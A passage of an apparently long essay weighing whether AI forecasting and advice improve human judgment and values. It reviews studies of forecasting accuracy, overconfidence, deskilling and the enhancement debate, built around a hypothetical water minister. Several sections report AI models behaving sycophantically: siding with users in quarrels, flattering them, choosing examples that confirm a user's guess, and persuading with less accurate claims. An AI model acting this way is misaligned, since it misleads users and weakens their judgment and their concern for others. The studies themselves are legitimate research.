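Long-range forecasts take too long to score, so *ForecastBench-Sim* (Lee, Merrill and Karger, 2026) tested AI models on Freeciv, a computer strategy game in which rival civilisations grow, trade and fight. The models read a report on the game at turn 60 and predicted events between 30 and 210 turns later. The researchers then let the game run on to score the predictions. Across nine models, most or all of them from 2025, the average Brier score (lower is better) rose from 0.205 at the nearest date to 0.264 at the furthest, which is worse than the 0.25 a forecaster would get by answering 50 per cent every time. In a related analysis, a model gave a level that it thought a civilisation's treasury had only a 10 per cent chance of falling below. At the longest range, the treasury fell below that level about half the time.

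Newer models may do better, and results from a game with fixed rules and simple computer opponents may not carry over to real countries. Forecasts of real events are more encouraging, though they cover much shorter periods. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025) found that several models beat the market when they forecast well in advance, but that the market overtook them as news came in close to the event. Lee and colleagues can also score causal forecasts by reloading a saved game, changing one thing, such as a civilisation's form of government, and seeing what happens, though they have so far done this only as a demonstration.

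Alexander reports that top human and AI forecasters have underestimated AI's progress every year. In the summer of 2026, they gave only a 5 per cent chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Prize problems, seven famous mathematical questions, before the end of the year. An OpenAI model has solved one of them, the Navier–Stokes problem. A single 5 per cent event proves little, but repeated errors in the same direction suggest that the usual method of starting from past rates of change fails when the pace is increasing.

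A forecast that changes a decision may also be impossible to check. If a minister reads that a canal will make wells fail and cancels it, nobody learns whether the forecast was right. Conditional prediction markets cancel bets whose condition is not met. So a system's score on such questions comes only from the projects that went ahead, which are disproportionately those it rated safe or whose backers ignored its warnings.

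### What remains of the gap argument

AI can amplify foresight on short-term questions with clear answers, and the trials in economics suggest that it is becoming able to do so for many ordinary policies. Ord's complaint that humanity lacks foresight is weaker than it was in 2020. The largest gains are in cost and reach. According to Alexander, a team of superforecasters takes weeks and charges thousands of dollars. An AI system can answer a minister's fiftieth question as cheaply as her first.

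The gain in accuracy over good human forecasters is small. On the market questions that superforecasters answered in July 2024, their Brier score was 0.083 and the market's was 0.100, a difference of about a sixth. The Brier score does not count the serious errors that the break-even rule concerns, but an improvement of this size looks far too small for a minister whose AI has multiplied the number and size of her projects. A minister who previously used no forecasts at all would gain more.

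The versions of the argument that concern the decision-maker herself still hold almost entirely. Every benchmark supplies the question, but the minister has to think of her own. Developers could help by building systems that suggest questions, as Cassi's already does when it breaks a large question into smaller ones, so that the wells come up even if she doesn't ask about them. She may still use the answer only to confirm her plan, like the nine people in Ming's pilot. Or she may believe it and build anyway, as Japan's leaders went to war in 1941 despite a good forecast of defeat. If she builds anyway, cheap forecasts matter most to the forty villages, which could never have hired superforecasters but can now ask the same system as the minister.

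## Whether people who use AI judge better

The water minister can now get a forecast about as good as an expert forecaster's, but she still has to decide how much to trust it, which of her AI system's suggestions to follow, and whether to pay for a trial season first. Studies of how AI affects decisions like these seem to conflict. People with an AI assistant made better decisions in some experiments and worse ones in others, and in a field trial in Kenya, one assistant helped some users and hurt others.

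### More right answers and too much confidence

Judgment includes knowing how likely one is to be wrong. Fernandes, Villa and colleagues tested this in *AI Makes You Smarter, But None The Wiser* (2024). They gave 246 people in the United States twenty logic questions from the Law School Admission Test and required them to consult OpenAI's GPT-4o at least once per question. Participants answered 12.98 questions correctly on average, compared with 9.45 in an earlier sample of 3,543 people who had no help. GPT-4o alone averaged 13.65, so the participants would have done slightly better by copying its answers.

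Participants answered 13 of 20 questions correctly on average but thought they had answered 16.5 correctly. Even the 22 best performers, who all scored 16, guessed nearly 18 on average. Participants' confidence in individual answers was also a weak guide to whether those answers were right. On a scale from 0 to 100, it averaged 82 for right answers and 77 for wrong ones. Given one right and one wrong answer from the same person, the right one had the higher confidence rating only about 62 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

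Most of the error seems to have come from overrating the AI. Participants guessed they would have solved 11.6 questions alone, about two more than the unaided sample did, and that GPT-4o would have solved 17.7 alone, about four more than it did. People with more technical knowledge of AI overestimated their scores slightly more than others. Aalto University's *AI use makes us overestimate our cognitive performance* reports that most users pasted in the question, read one reply and moved on. In a second study, with 452 people and a separate group without AI, Fernandes and colleagues paid participants for accurate self-assessment and found the same pattern.

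The AI cut mistakes by a third, well short of what a minister with ten times as many projects would need to break even. If she resembles these participants, she will also believe her error rate is half what it is, and so see less reason to pay for a trial season.

For *Research: Executives Who Used Gen AI Made Worse Predictions*, Parra-Moyano, Reinmoeller and Schmedders (2025) asked nearly 300 managers and executives to forecast Nvidia's share price. Some then consulted ChatGPT and others talked to colleagues before forecasting again. Those who used ChatGPT became more optimistic and more confident, and their new forecasts were worse than their first ones, while those who talked to colleagues became more cautious and more accurate.

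This is weaker evidence than the number of managers suggests, because all of them were forecasting the same share. Had Nvidia's price jumped, the optimists would have appeared to have better judgment. But separate research suggests that the AI contributed. Chen, Green and colleagues (2025), in *What Does ChatGPT Make of Historical Stock Returns?*, found that language models' forecasts extend recent trends in share prices, although the returns on individual shares tend to reverse. The forecasts were also too optimistic overall, and their ranges were too narrow. A manager who asked a model about a company whose shares had been soaring would have received a forecast of further rises.

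*Beyond the Steeper Curve* (Koch, 2026), a review of research on AI and self-assessment, describes an experiment with 301 people in which longer explanations made them more confident in an AI system's answers but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. In another experiment, people's confidence in their own judgment followed the confidence the AI expressed, and the effect lasted after the AI was gone.

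### Advisers that agree with their users

Sycophancy, the tendency of an AI system to agree with, flatter or validate its user, could lead it to repeat the user's own views back as advice. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (*Science*, 2026), Cheng, Lee and colleagues began by measuring how common it is. They gave 11 leading models requests for advice, descriptions of harmful acts, and 2,000 posts from a forum where people ask whether they behaved badly in a quarrel. The forum's users had judged the writer of every post to be in the wrong, but the models sided with the writer in 51 per cent of the quarrels. Across all the prompts, the models endorsed the user's actions 49 per cent more often than people did.

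Three experiments with 2,405 participants tested how such endorsement affects people. In the most realistic one, 800 people discussed a quarrel from their own lives with an AI model for eight rounds. One version of the model endorsed its users about as often as commercial systems do, and the other did not. People who talked to the agreeable version felt about 25 per cent more "in the right" and were about 10 per cent less willing to apologise or make amends. The effects were larger when participants only imagined being in a quarrel. Telling them that the reply came from a person rather than an AI made no difference.

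A possible reason, reported in an earlier version of the paper (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025), is that the agreeable model's replies were less likely to mention the other person or their point of view. In the minister's case, the other people are those who live in the forty villages.

Agreement from a chatbot can also mislead someone who reasons well. In *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, Batista and Griffiths (2026) had 557 people try to work out a rule for groups of three numbers. Everyone started with 2-4-6. They guessed the rule, saw another group from a chatbot, and guessed again, for three rounds. The rule was that all three numbers are even, but a natural first guess is narrower, such as "even numbers that go up by two". Of the people who saw randomly chosen examples, 29.5 per cent found the rule, compared with 5.9 per cent of those who talked to OpenAI's GPT-5.1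 with no special instructions. The GPT-5.1 group also grew more confident as they went.

A little arithmetic shows why. Suppose a player thinks her narrow rule and the true one equally likely, and reckons that one in ten groups of even numbers would go up by two by chance. She then sees 8-10-12. If the example were random, Bayes' rule would put the probability of her narrow rule at

$$\frac{0.5 \times 1}{0.5 \times 1 + 0.5 \times 0.1} \approx 91\%,$$

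and a second such example would take it to 99 per cent. But a chatbot that picks examples to fit her guess would show her 8-10-12 whichever rule was true, so she has learned nothing and should still be at 50. Her only mistake is about how the chatbot chooses. A minister who asks for examples of canals like hers is in the same position if the AI looks for successful ones.

These two results made researchers pessimistic. Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, asked 249 researchers to predict the effect of AI advice in the paper's experiment. Of these, 82.3 per cent predicted that it would push people further in the direction they already leaned, but it pushed them the other way.

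Conlon and Schwardmann ran an experiment with 1,500 participants and 30 kinds of decision, such as dividing savings between investments, sharing money with a stranger and updating a belief on new evidence. Each person faced ten of these decisions and first said which way they were leaning. The researchers then randomly assigned people to decide alone, after a chat with an ordinary AI model, or after a chat with a model instructed to be more sycophantic.

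The ordinary model was sycophantic, offering 63 per cent more arguments for the user's leaning than against it. Yet the gap between the choices of people who had leaned in opposite directions shrank by 0.22 standard deviations. If people are dividing £100 and their choices typically vary by £25, that brings the two groups about £5.50 closer. In tasks with a correct answer, accuracy rose by 0.12 standard deviations, enough to move someone from the middle of the ranking past about five people in every hundred. The more sycophantic version weakened the convergence between the two groups, but people who used it ended up no further apart than people who had decided alone.

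The likely explanation is that a biased adviser still passes on information. For every eight reasons to build the canal, the minister would hear roughly five against it, and one of those might be the wells, which she might never have thought of herself.

Conlon and Schwardmann's result is the best evidence that AI advice improves ordinary choices, but the convergence they found is an improvement only if people's earlier choices were too extreme. In the tasks about preferences, such as how much to give away, no answer is correct, and people may rightly differ because their values do. The only sign of improvement the researchers could measure there was that people felt more confident they had chosen well, and the law-school questions show that such confidence is weak evidence that they had.

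### The level of flattery that people like

Whether sycophancy gets worse depends partly on what users want. Participants in the *Science* experiments trusted the agreeable model more and were keener to use it again. Cheng and colleagues conclude that companies have little incentive to fix the sycophancy. Conlon and Schwardmann, however, found that their extra-sycophantic model was less popular than the ordinary one. They also sent the opening messages from their experiment to 54 other models and saw no clear trend towards more flattery over time.

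Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, help reconcile the two findings. They gave OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini different sets of instructions. When a simulated user kept pressing it to change its answers to factual questions, the unmodified model was right 59.6 per cent of the time, compared with 81.9 per cent for a version told to put accuracy before agreement and 8.7 per cent for a version told to agree. About 400 people then each discussed policy or worked on emails with one of the versions. They rated the accurate version less respectful and less satisfying than the others, but liked the flattering versions no better than the unmodified one.

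Assistants seem to flatter about as much as their users enjoy. Companies gain little by adding more flattery and may lose customers by removing it. A change of instructions made the model much harder to talk out of a right answer, which supports the view that developers can build AI with better judgment, but the risk of losing customers is a reason they might not. People who talked to the accurate version did not change their opinions more often, although they were more likely to end up less sure.

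### The same advice, opposite results

Most of these experiments lasted less than an hour. In 2023 Nicholas Otis and colleagues followed 640 owners of small Kenyan businesses, including poultry farms, restaurants and internet cafés, for several months. They gave half the owners an assistant that ran on GPT-4 and answered questions through WhatsApp, and the other half a standard business guide. They then surveyed all the owners about their revenues and profits four times over two months (Otis, Clarke and colleagues, 2024, *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance*).

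On average, the assistant made no detectable difference. But owners whose businesses had been doing worse than the median beforehand did nearly 10 per cent worse because of it, while those above the median may have gained about 15 per cent. The gain is less certain than the loss because it could more easily be due to chance ($p = 0.07$). If a weak shop earned 100 a month and a strong one 300, the assistant would leave them with about 90 and 345, so the strong shop would earn nearly four times as much as the weak one instead of three.

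The researchers changed their explanation for why the weaker owners did worse. In the 2024 draft, they said these owners had asked about harder problems. In the published version, *The Uneven Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Entrepreneurial Performance*, they reported that both groups asked similar questions and got similar advice, but followed different parts of it. According to Columbia Business School, where one of the researchers teaches, weaker owners tended to follow generic tips such as cutting prices or spending more on advertising, while stronger owners picked suggestions that suited their circumstances. This second explanation also deserves some caution, because the researchers looked for a reason only after seeing the result and had already dropped their first one.

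The explanation is plausible, however, because the assistant answered each question with three to five suggestions and the owner had to judge which to use. If so, the assistant amplified the effects of its user's judgment, whether good or bad, which is close to what the gap argument predicts. It is not obvious whether a minister would count as a strong or a weak performer, since she may be good at winning elections and bad at making decisions about canals.

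### Trust in an assistant that is wrong

People can choose among suggestions more easily if they notice when an adviser is unreliable. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments on whether they do. Participants answered 30 two-choice questions on physics, probability, logic and general facts, then discussed five of them with an AI model. The researchers had instructed some models to always argue for the right answer and others to always argue for the wrong one.

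When people saw the correct answer after each conversation, they quickly learned which model to trust. By the end they were following the reliable model 67 per cent of the time and the unreliable one 21 per cent. Without that feedback, they didn't learn to tell the models apart. A model that had been wrong in every earlier conversation still persuaded them 48 per cent of the time, against 38 per cent for one that had always been right, and the researchers count the two as equally persuasive. Trust began high and fell only when people saw proof of error. In the experiment that compared AI and human advisers, people followed the AI 83 per cent of the time and the humans 65 per cent.

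The models in these experiments were told to argue for falsehoods, unlike an ordinary assistant. The questions were also hard, and people in an earlier trial got only about half of them right. Even so, the result fits the others. Conlon and Schwardmann's participants became more accurate because their adviser was mostly right, and people would apparently have followed it almost as readily had it been wrong. Prompt feedback protects users, but a minister gets none when a canal takes five years to damage the wells.

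### When the AI is switched off

Most of these experiments measured how well people did while using AI. Results are often worse when people are tested without it. Koch describes a field experiment in which 994 school students practised mathematics with assistants built on GPT-4. Students with a plain chatbot did 48 per cent better during practice than those with no AI, but 17 per cent worse in a later exam without the chatbot. A second assistant, designed to make students reason before they saw an answer, raised practice scores by 127 per cent and largely prevented the later loss.

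People who use AI can also lose skills they already have. Maier, Schwabe and colleagues (2026), in *Designing Against Deskilling*, cite a study in which experienced endoscopists, after months of working with AI, detected fewer precancerous growths without it. They also point out that the mathematics students had not noticed they were doing worse. Something similar may happen in offices. Koch discusses a survey of 319 knowledge workers in which those who trusted AI more put less effort into critical thinking and those more confident in their own ability put in more, though a survey cannot show what caused these differences.

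Losing a skill does not always matter. Few people regret that calculators have made them worse at long division, since calculators are reliable and always available. But a minister who no longer weighs options herself cannot tell when the AI weighs them badly, and the participants in Jones and colleagues' study were poor at noticing such errors anyway.

Preventing the loss does not require withholding answers, which can discourage weaker learners and lead others to switch to a chatbot that gives answers more freely. In an experiment by Maier and colleagues, 704 people practised adding and multiplying fractions with an assistant that gave hints by default and full solutions on request. Between exercises, some people saw a message that told them how much help they had been requesting and what that meant for their learning, and asked them to think about whether they understood. Others earned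 more points for using less help: up to 10 for a correct answer without the AI or with only general guidance, and 1 if they had asked for the solution.

The message about people's own behaviour roughly halved the odds that they asked for a full solution, and raised the odds of a correct answer on a later test without AI by half. If people would otherwise have got 50 per cent of the test right, they would get about 60 per cent right with the message. The points offered as a reward changed nothing. This is weak evidence against the incentives view, since points in an arithmetic exercise are very different from an election. Nobody has shown that such a message would help someone keep her judgment about canals, but it is easy to provide and leaves the user free to ask for whatever she wants.

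### Why the experiments disagree

Much of the apparent conflict comes from what the researchers compared the AI with.

| Study | What the AI's users were compared with | Result for the AI's users |
|---|---|---|
| Fernandes and colleagues | People with no help | More right answers, but twice as many mistakes as they thought |
| Conlon and Schwardmann | People with no help | Less extreme and slightly more accurate choices |
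| Otis and colleagues | Owners with a business guide | No average effect, with gains for strong owners and losses for weak ones |
| Parra-Moyano and colleagues | Managers who talked to colleagues | Worse forecasts |
| Cheng and colleagues | Users of a less agreeable AI model | More certainty of being right, less willingness to make amends |
| Batista and Griffiths | Players who saw random examples | Far fewer discoveries of the rule |

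AI advice mostly looks good compared with no advice and bad compared with better advice. Conlon and Schwardmann point out that the *Science* experiments had no group without AI, so both results can be true. Their own results also fit Cheng and colleagues' finding that flattery does harm, since people got less benefit from their extra-sycophantic model. The managers are an exception, because they did worse after using ChatGPT than they had with their own first guesses. A minister who would otherwise have decided alone will probably gain from using AI, but she may well lose if it replaces the hydrologist who would have argued with her or the treasury official who found the arithmetic mistake.

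Whether AI improves judgment also depends on the task. When someone divides money or updates a belief, the AI has useful information that the user lacks. When someone describes a quarrel, the AI has only that person's account, so it can add little except sympathy or doubt. The canal involves both kinds of task. The AI can give the minister a lot of information about groundwater, but if she asks whether the villagers are being unreasonable, it has only her account.

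Newer models should help where the problem was wrong answers. GPT-4o solved fewer than 14 of the 20 law-school questions, and the strongest models of late 2026 would probably solve nearly all of them. A person who copied their answers and guessed her score at 16.5 would underestimate it, without having become any better at judging herself. She would be overconfident again on any task where the AI is weaker than it sounds, such as an open-ended problem that nobody can check. Some other problems remain with newer models. Batista and Griffiths used GPT-5.1, two years newer than the model in Kenya, and it still led most players to a confident wrong answer.

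### Decisions that affect other people

Hardly any of this research is on people making high-stakes decisions. Most participants were online volunteers or students who spent a few minutes on a task and had little to lose. The managers were real decision-makers, but they were guessing a share price, not running their companies. The closest cases are the Kenyan owners, who risked their own income, and the endoscopists, whose patients bore the risk. Some people in both groups did worse. Koch similarly criticizes research on self-assessment for relying heavily on law-school questions, school mathematics and surveys of office workers.

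There is little evidence on how AI affects the judgment of ministers and generals, because there are few of them, none will let a researcher decide at random who gets advice, and their choices are often secret and take years to play out. It is hard to say what such evidence would show. An AI system's flattery may do a minister less harm than it does a volunteer working alone at a laptop, because she has officials, auditors and political rivals who will tell her what is wrong with her plan. But officials flatter too, and power itself may make her overconfident.

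Otis and colleagues' design would also work for smaller governments. A country with several hundred town councils could randomly give half of them an AI adviser for their building projects and the other half the same amount of money to spend on an engineer. Five years later, researchers could compare overspending, complaints and projects that the councils had to undo. They would also need a record of what each council planned to do before it asked for advice, as Conlon and Schwardmann had for their participants. Without one, they couldn't tell whether the AI had changed a decision or only written it up.

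## Whether greater ability improves values

Better forecasts and advice would not stop the callous minister from building the canal, because her fault is in what she cares about. The villages would have a better chance if people who became more capable also tended to care about more people. Philosophers argued about this before AI models could advise anyone, mostly in relation to *cognitive enhancement*. The term means improving memory, attention or reasoning through drugs, genetic changes or older methods such as schooling.

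### The quarrel over enhancement

Persson and Savulescu hold that harming is easier than helping, and they think cleverer people could be more dangerous. Cognitive enhancement would speed up science, which keeps bringing weapons of mass destruction within reach of smaller groups. Only a tiny fraction of people would want to use them, but a population of billions is bound to include some. The danger therefore grows until people also become morally better, which for Persson and Savulescu means more altruistic and just.

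The break-even rule applies here too. If enhancement let ten times as many people make a deadly virus, the share of them who wanted to release it would have to fall by 90% to keep the danger the same.

John Harris argued in *Moral Enhancement and Freedom* (2011) that moral enhancement must consist largely of cognitive enhancement. He reasoned that people have to work out what is best all things considered in order to act well, and that prejudices such as racism rest partly on false beliefs that education can correct. In a passage quoted in *Normal Human Variation*, Harris and Sarah Chan say the most reliable means of moral improvement are education, the influence of parents and peers, example and moral reasoning. They would welcome "good pills" but think these are as far off as ever. In one experiment, people given the antidepressant citalopram were less willing to endorse killing one person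 to save several, but deciding whether that is an improvement takes moral reasoning.

Persson and Savulescu answer that people often fail to do what they know is right. Harris himself says that we are "lamentably bad" at doing what we know we should. Persson and Savulescu suggest that this failure is why morals have improved so little since Confucius and Socrates, despite centuries of moral education. Learning that racism is false does not remove hostility to strangers, which in their view resurfaced in Yugoslavia and Rwanda in the 1990s.

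The two sides later moved closer. Persson and Savulescu (2016), in *Moral Bioenhancement, Freedom and Reason*, quote Harris's admission that they are not "so far apart". Harris still maintained that someone who knows what is right but lacks sympathy for the global poor has no moral problem, and that weakness of will calls only for "stiffening the sinews". Persson and Savulescu reply that this can only mean strengthening motivation, which they call moral enhancement. They also grant that sympathy is often misdirected towards suffering close at hand, so good action also needs reasoned judgment. Harris (2016), in *Moral Blindness*, distinguishes improving morality from merely increasing people's motivation to be moral.

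His distinction matters for the minister. Stronger motivation to do what she thinks is right could save the wells if she believes she owes the villages water but is tempted by the election to act otherwise. It would change nothing if she sincerely believes that people who vote for the other party have no claim on her. In that case, only a change in her beliefs about what she owes them would help, and Harris is right that this takes reasoning.

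Elizabeth Fenton accepts that science carries this danger but argues in *The perils of failing to enhance* (2010) that Persson and Savulescu's position undermines itself. Improving morals by biological means would require a great deal more science, and cognitive enhancement would speed up that science, so holding back enhancement would delay the remedy. Standing still is also dangerous, since cleverer scientists might be needed to deal with climate change. Fenton adds that Persson and Savulescu undervalue the benefits of progress when they compare it to a lottery with a 1 per cent chance of losing everything and a 2 per cent chance of a small gain. The gain is small only for people whose lives already go well, and many people live with disease or failing crops.

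Persson and Savulescu, who want both kinds of enhancement at once, reply that they called scientific progress worse only "in one respect". They also think that even a slight risk of ending worthwhile life on Earth deserves special weight. These points answer the charge of inconsistency but don't explain how the moral research would finish in time, and Persson and Savulescu concede that it may take too long.

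Gordon and Ragonese's *Cognitive and Moral Enhancement* (2022) proposes that new cognitive enhancers go first, under regulation, to scientists working on moral enhancement. Once those scientists had produced a safe and effective moral enhancer, anyone else who wanted a cognitive enhancer would have to take the moral one first. Forethought's plan to build AI tools that improve judgment ahead of other tools has a similar logic. Gordon and Ragonese's plan needs an authority that can ration the enhancer, and rationing AI would be hard because more than a billion people already use it.

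Carter and Gordon, in *On Cognitive and Moral Enhancement*, object that nobody can aim at cognitive enhancement while forbidding moral enhancement, or the reverse. They imagine Derek, who memorises sports statistics until his friendships collapse and he can no longer make everyday decisions. Derek knows more facts than most people, but his mind is in a poor state because he does not know how to live. Improving a mind therefore includes making it wiser, and most philosophers who write about wisdom think it incompatible with wickedness. Improving moral feelings also means improving some thinking, since gratitude, for example, involves judging that someone has done you a favour.

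Carter and Gordon do not claim that one kind of enhancement is enough to produce the other. They recommend asking what each proposed enhancement would do, for example whether people would treat one another better and whether dangerous technology would be easier to misuse. This advice is sensible but leaves most of the original worry in place, because their argument is about improving a whole mind, while the minister's AI supplies route comparisons and tenders. It adds to her instrumental capability but may not make her wiser, just as Derek's statistics do not make him wiser.

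### Reasoning and the widening of concern

The best-known evidence on Harris's side comes from Pinker's *The Better Angels of Our Nature* (2011), which describes a long decline in violence. In western Europe, for instance, the murder rate fell from about 40 per 100,000 people a year in the fourteenth century to 1.3 at the end of the twentieth. Pinker credits much of the decline to reason. Intelligence test scores rose so much over the twentieth century that an average teenager of today would have scored 130 in 1910. The gains, known as the Flynn effect, were largest in abstract reasoning, which people also use to imagine themselves in someone else's position. Pinker wrote that the idea of a matching "moral Flynn effect" is not crazy. *Are We Becoming Morally Smarter?*, published in *Reason*, goes further and argues that better abstract reasoning has made people better at moral reasoning about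 strangers.

Pinker also gives an argument for why this should happen. Someone who tells another person "it is bad for you to hurt me" has to accept that it is bad to hurt the other person too, because "me" and "you" are logically interchangeable. The argument requires that people care about their own well-being, and that they live among others who can affect it and whom they need to persuade. The minister may not meet the second condition. If forty poor villages can do nothing to her, she never has to justify the canal to them, and the argument does not apply.

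The history is also open to dispute. Most of the fall in murder came before 1900, so the rise in test scores cannot have caused it. Schooling, wealth, policing and voting rights all grew alongside reasoning, and any of them could have widened people's concern for others. Bourke (2019), in *Rise and Rise of Sexual Violence*, objects that Pinker's figures on sexual violence come from British and American sources and that the main American survey misses assaults in prisons. IdeaFestival's *Our broad, sober, rational, far-reaching sympathies* quotes the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel, who is uneasy that Pinker's book congratulates educated Western liberals on their outlook.

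The main difficulty in applying the fall in everyday violence to the gap argument is that it is weak evidence about the risk of rare catastrophes. Persson and Savulescu accept Pinker's estimate that twentieth-century wars would have killed two billion people, instead of about 100 million, if their death rate had matched that of a typical tribal society. They answer that one war could now kill everyone. The computer scientist Aaron Clauset calculated in 2018 that the long peace between great powers would have to last at least another century before the statistics could distinguish it from a lucky run.

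Experiments can separate ability from the other things that changed. Proto, Rustichini and Sofianos (2019), in *Intelligence, Personality, and Gains from Cooperation in Repeated Interactions*, sorted people into groups that differed in intelligence test scores but were otherwise similar, and had them play a prisoner's dilemma repeatedly. In this game each of two players does better by cheating, whatever the other does, but both do worse if both cheat than if both cooperate. According to the 2014 version of the paper, the groups began with similar rates of cooperation. Cooperation then rose to almost 100 per cent in the higher-scoring groups and declined in the lower-scoring ones. Groups high in agreeableness or conscientiousness also cooperated more, but only for a while.

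A selfish player would behave like the higher-scoring groups. Suppose each player earns 3 a round when both cooperate and 1 when both cheat, and that a player who cheats a cooperator earns 4. After each round there is a probability $\delta$ of another, and anyone who is cheated never cooperates again. Cooperating pays as well as cheating if

$$\frac{3}{1-\delta} \;\ge\; 4 + \frac{\delta}{1-\delta},$$

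which holds whenever $\delta$ is at least one third. With a three-in-four chance of another round, steady cooperation earns 12 on average and cheating earns 7. No player needs to care about the other to see this, only to think ahead. Proto and colleagues found the effect of intelligence to be strong in games with such a trade-off between short-run gains and long-run losses, which is what the selfish explanation predicts.

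A follow-up experiment by an overlapping team supports the same conclusion. In *Intelligence Disclosure and Cooperation in Repeated Interactions*, Lambrecht, Proto and colleagues told players one another's test scores. Cooperation fell because higher scorers trusted lower-scoring partners less. In some versions of a second game, where players gain by coordinating but prefer different outcomes, the higher scorers tried to force the outcome they preferred. The experiments are good evidence that able people manage long relationships better, but they provide no evidence that able people have kinder aims. A minister who will never face the villages again is close to the case where $\delta$ is zero.

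Evidence on education is similarly hard to interpret. In a 2004 paper, the economists Lance Lochner and Enrico Moretti used changes in American school-leaving laws to estimate that a one-year increase in average schooling cuts arrests by about 11 per cent. That supports Harris, but schooling also raises wages, and people with good jobs have more to lose from a conviction.

### Able people with terrible aims

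At the Nuremberg trials, the prison psychologist Gustave Gilbert gave the leading Nazi defendants an intelligence test, and their average score was 128, compared with a population average of 100. Eight of the fifteen officials who met at Wannsee in January 1942 to organise the murder of Europe's Jews held doctorates. By 1933 Germans had won more Nobel prizes in science than any other nation. Small groups can also combine high ability with bad values. The Japanese sect Aum Shinrikyo recruited trained chemists and doctors, and in 1995 its members released nerve gas on the Tokyo subway, killing more than a dozen people.

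In *Enlightenment Wars*, Pinker responds to critics who blame modern thought for such crimes. He argues that slavery, racism and genocide are as old as civilisation, and that only Enlightenment thinkers set out to abolish them. Even if he is right, the cases still count against relying on ability to produce good values, because they show that great ability does not prevent terrible aims. Showing that ability makes such aims more likely would require comparing able people with everyone else, and the evidence there, which links more schooling to less crime, suggests the opposite.

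Some psychologists suspected that cleverer people are better at defending what they already believe. In *Motivated Numeracy and Enlightened Self-Government* (2017), Dan Kahan and colleagues showed 1,111 Americans a small table of invented results for a skin cream. Of the people who used the cream, 223 got better and 75 got worse; of those who did not, 107 got better and 21 got worse. The users did worse overall, since 75 per cent of them improved against 84 per cent of the others, but someone who looked only at the largest number would think the cream worked. People who were good with numbers were more likely to read the table correctly.

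Other participants saw the same figures presented as results of a ban on carrying concealed handguns, and their politics affected their answers. Among people who were good with numbers, those whose party liked the right answer were about 45 percentage points more likely to find it than those whose party disliked it. Among people who were bad with numbers, the gap was about 25 points. People who were good with numbers seemed to do the harder calculation only when they disliked the easy answer.

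This result has not held up. Michael Stagnaro, Ben Tappin and David Rand repeated the test in 2023 on five political issues with a large, representative American sample. People again did better when the correct answer suited their politics, but more numerate people did better whether or not it suited them. So there is good evidence that people's commitments bias their reasoning, but little evidence that skill makes the bias worse.

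Professional moral reasoning does little to improve conduct. When Schwitzgebel and Joshua Rust surveyed American professors, about 60 per cent of the ethicists rated eating mammals as morally bad, compared with 19 per cent of professors outside philosophy. But 37 per cent of the ethicists had eaten a mammal at their last evening meal, not detectably fewer than the 45 per cent of non-philosophers. This illustrates Persson and Savulescu's point that people can know what is right without doing it.

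But discussion can change behaviour. In a 2020 experiment, Schwitzgebel, Bradford Cokelet and Peter Singer assigned 1,332 students to read about and discuss either the ethics of eating meat or charitable giving. Campus receipts showed that the share of purchases containing meat fell from 52 to 45 per cent in the first group and stayed at 52 in the second. The effect is modest, but it came from one article, an optional video and a fifty-minute discussion.

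### Any goal at any level of ability

Nick Bostrom's *orthogonality thesis*, set out in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), holds that almost any level of intelligence could in principle be combined with almost any final goal, meaning a goal that an agent pursues for its own sake. Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and choosing means to ends. An agent with this skill could work out how to make paperclips or cure malaria, but the skill does not determine which it wants to do.

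Bostrom's orthogonality thesis is compatible with there being moral truths, and even with beliefs about those truths moving people. An objector may say that a sufficiently intelligent agent would discover them and act on them, but a designer could still build an agent with other desires strong enough to outweigh its moral beliefs, or one that predicts and plans superbly and has no interest in moral questions. The thesis is hard to refute partly because Bostrom defines intelligence narrowly. On Carter and Gordon's richer idea of a flourishing mind, an agent that cared only about paperclips would have a serious cognitive defect.

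The thesis concerns which combinations of ability and values are possible, not how common they are. Suppose that 90 of a country's 100 ablest officials care about the villages, but only 60 of 100 less able ones do. Ability and concern tend to go together in this country, but the thesis still holds because some able officials are callous and some less able ones are kind. How often ability and concern go together depends on where agents come from. People share an evolved capacity for sympathy and grow up among others who teach them rules, whereas an AI system's goals depend on its training. The history of Nazi Germany had already shown that able people can be callous, so the thesis adds little about human ministers. It does mean that developers cannot expect an AI system to have good aims just because they have made it capable.

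### When an AI does the reasoning

The minister could also leave the moral thinking to her AI system, or argue with it until one of them gives way. The quarrel experiments, in which agreeable models made people less willing to apologise, show that an AI can weaken concern for others. AI can also shift political opinions. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues had nearly 77,000 people in Britain talk with AI models about 707 political issues, and the models changed many people's views. The most persuasive conversations contained many factual claims, but the methods that made models more persuasive also made their claims less accurate.

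Since these conversations persuaded people mostly through facts, they may have changed what people believed more than what they cared about. That would help a minister who mistakenly thinks the villages have other water, but do little for one who knows they don't. *Rage against the authority machines*, a 2024 paper on artificial moral advisers, points out that merely conforming to moral advice does not make anyone a better moral agent. A minister who spares the wells because her AI assistant recommends it may well drain them if she switches to an assistant that doesn't.

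People may become less scrupulous when a machine acts for them. In *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence Can Increase Dishonest Behaviour* (2025), Nils Köbis and colleagues paid people to report the roll of a die, with more money for higher numbers. About 95 per cent were honest when they made the report themselves. Others had a machine report for them and could only set its general goal, somewhere between accuracy and profit, and fewer than one in six chose honesty. The researchers assigned people at random, so the two groups presumably had much the same values, but the machine let people profit from a lie without telling it themselves. Similarly, a minister who asks a machine for "the fastest affordable route" never has to write down that it runs through someone else's groundwater.

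Developers could instead build AI that refuses harmful requests. Persson and Savulescu discuss an extreme version in a thought experiment they call the God Machine. This computer reads everyone's mind and makes anyone about to commit murder, torture or rape decide against it, without the person noticing. Harris finds it horrific, partly because nobody could regulate or challenge it. Persson and Savulescu suggest that an elected assembly could review its rules, though they would not let the assembly change some prohibitions. They do not count such interference as moral enhancement, because it prevents the act without changing the person's motives. An AI system that declined to help dry up forty wells would interfere far less, because the minister would know about the refusal and could look for another system that would help.

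## What power does to the judgment of those who hold it

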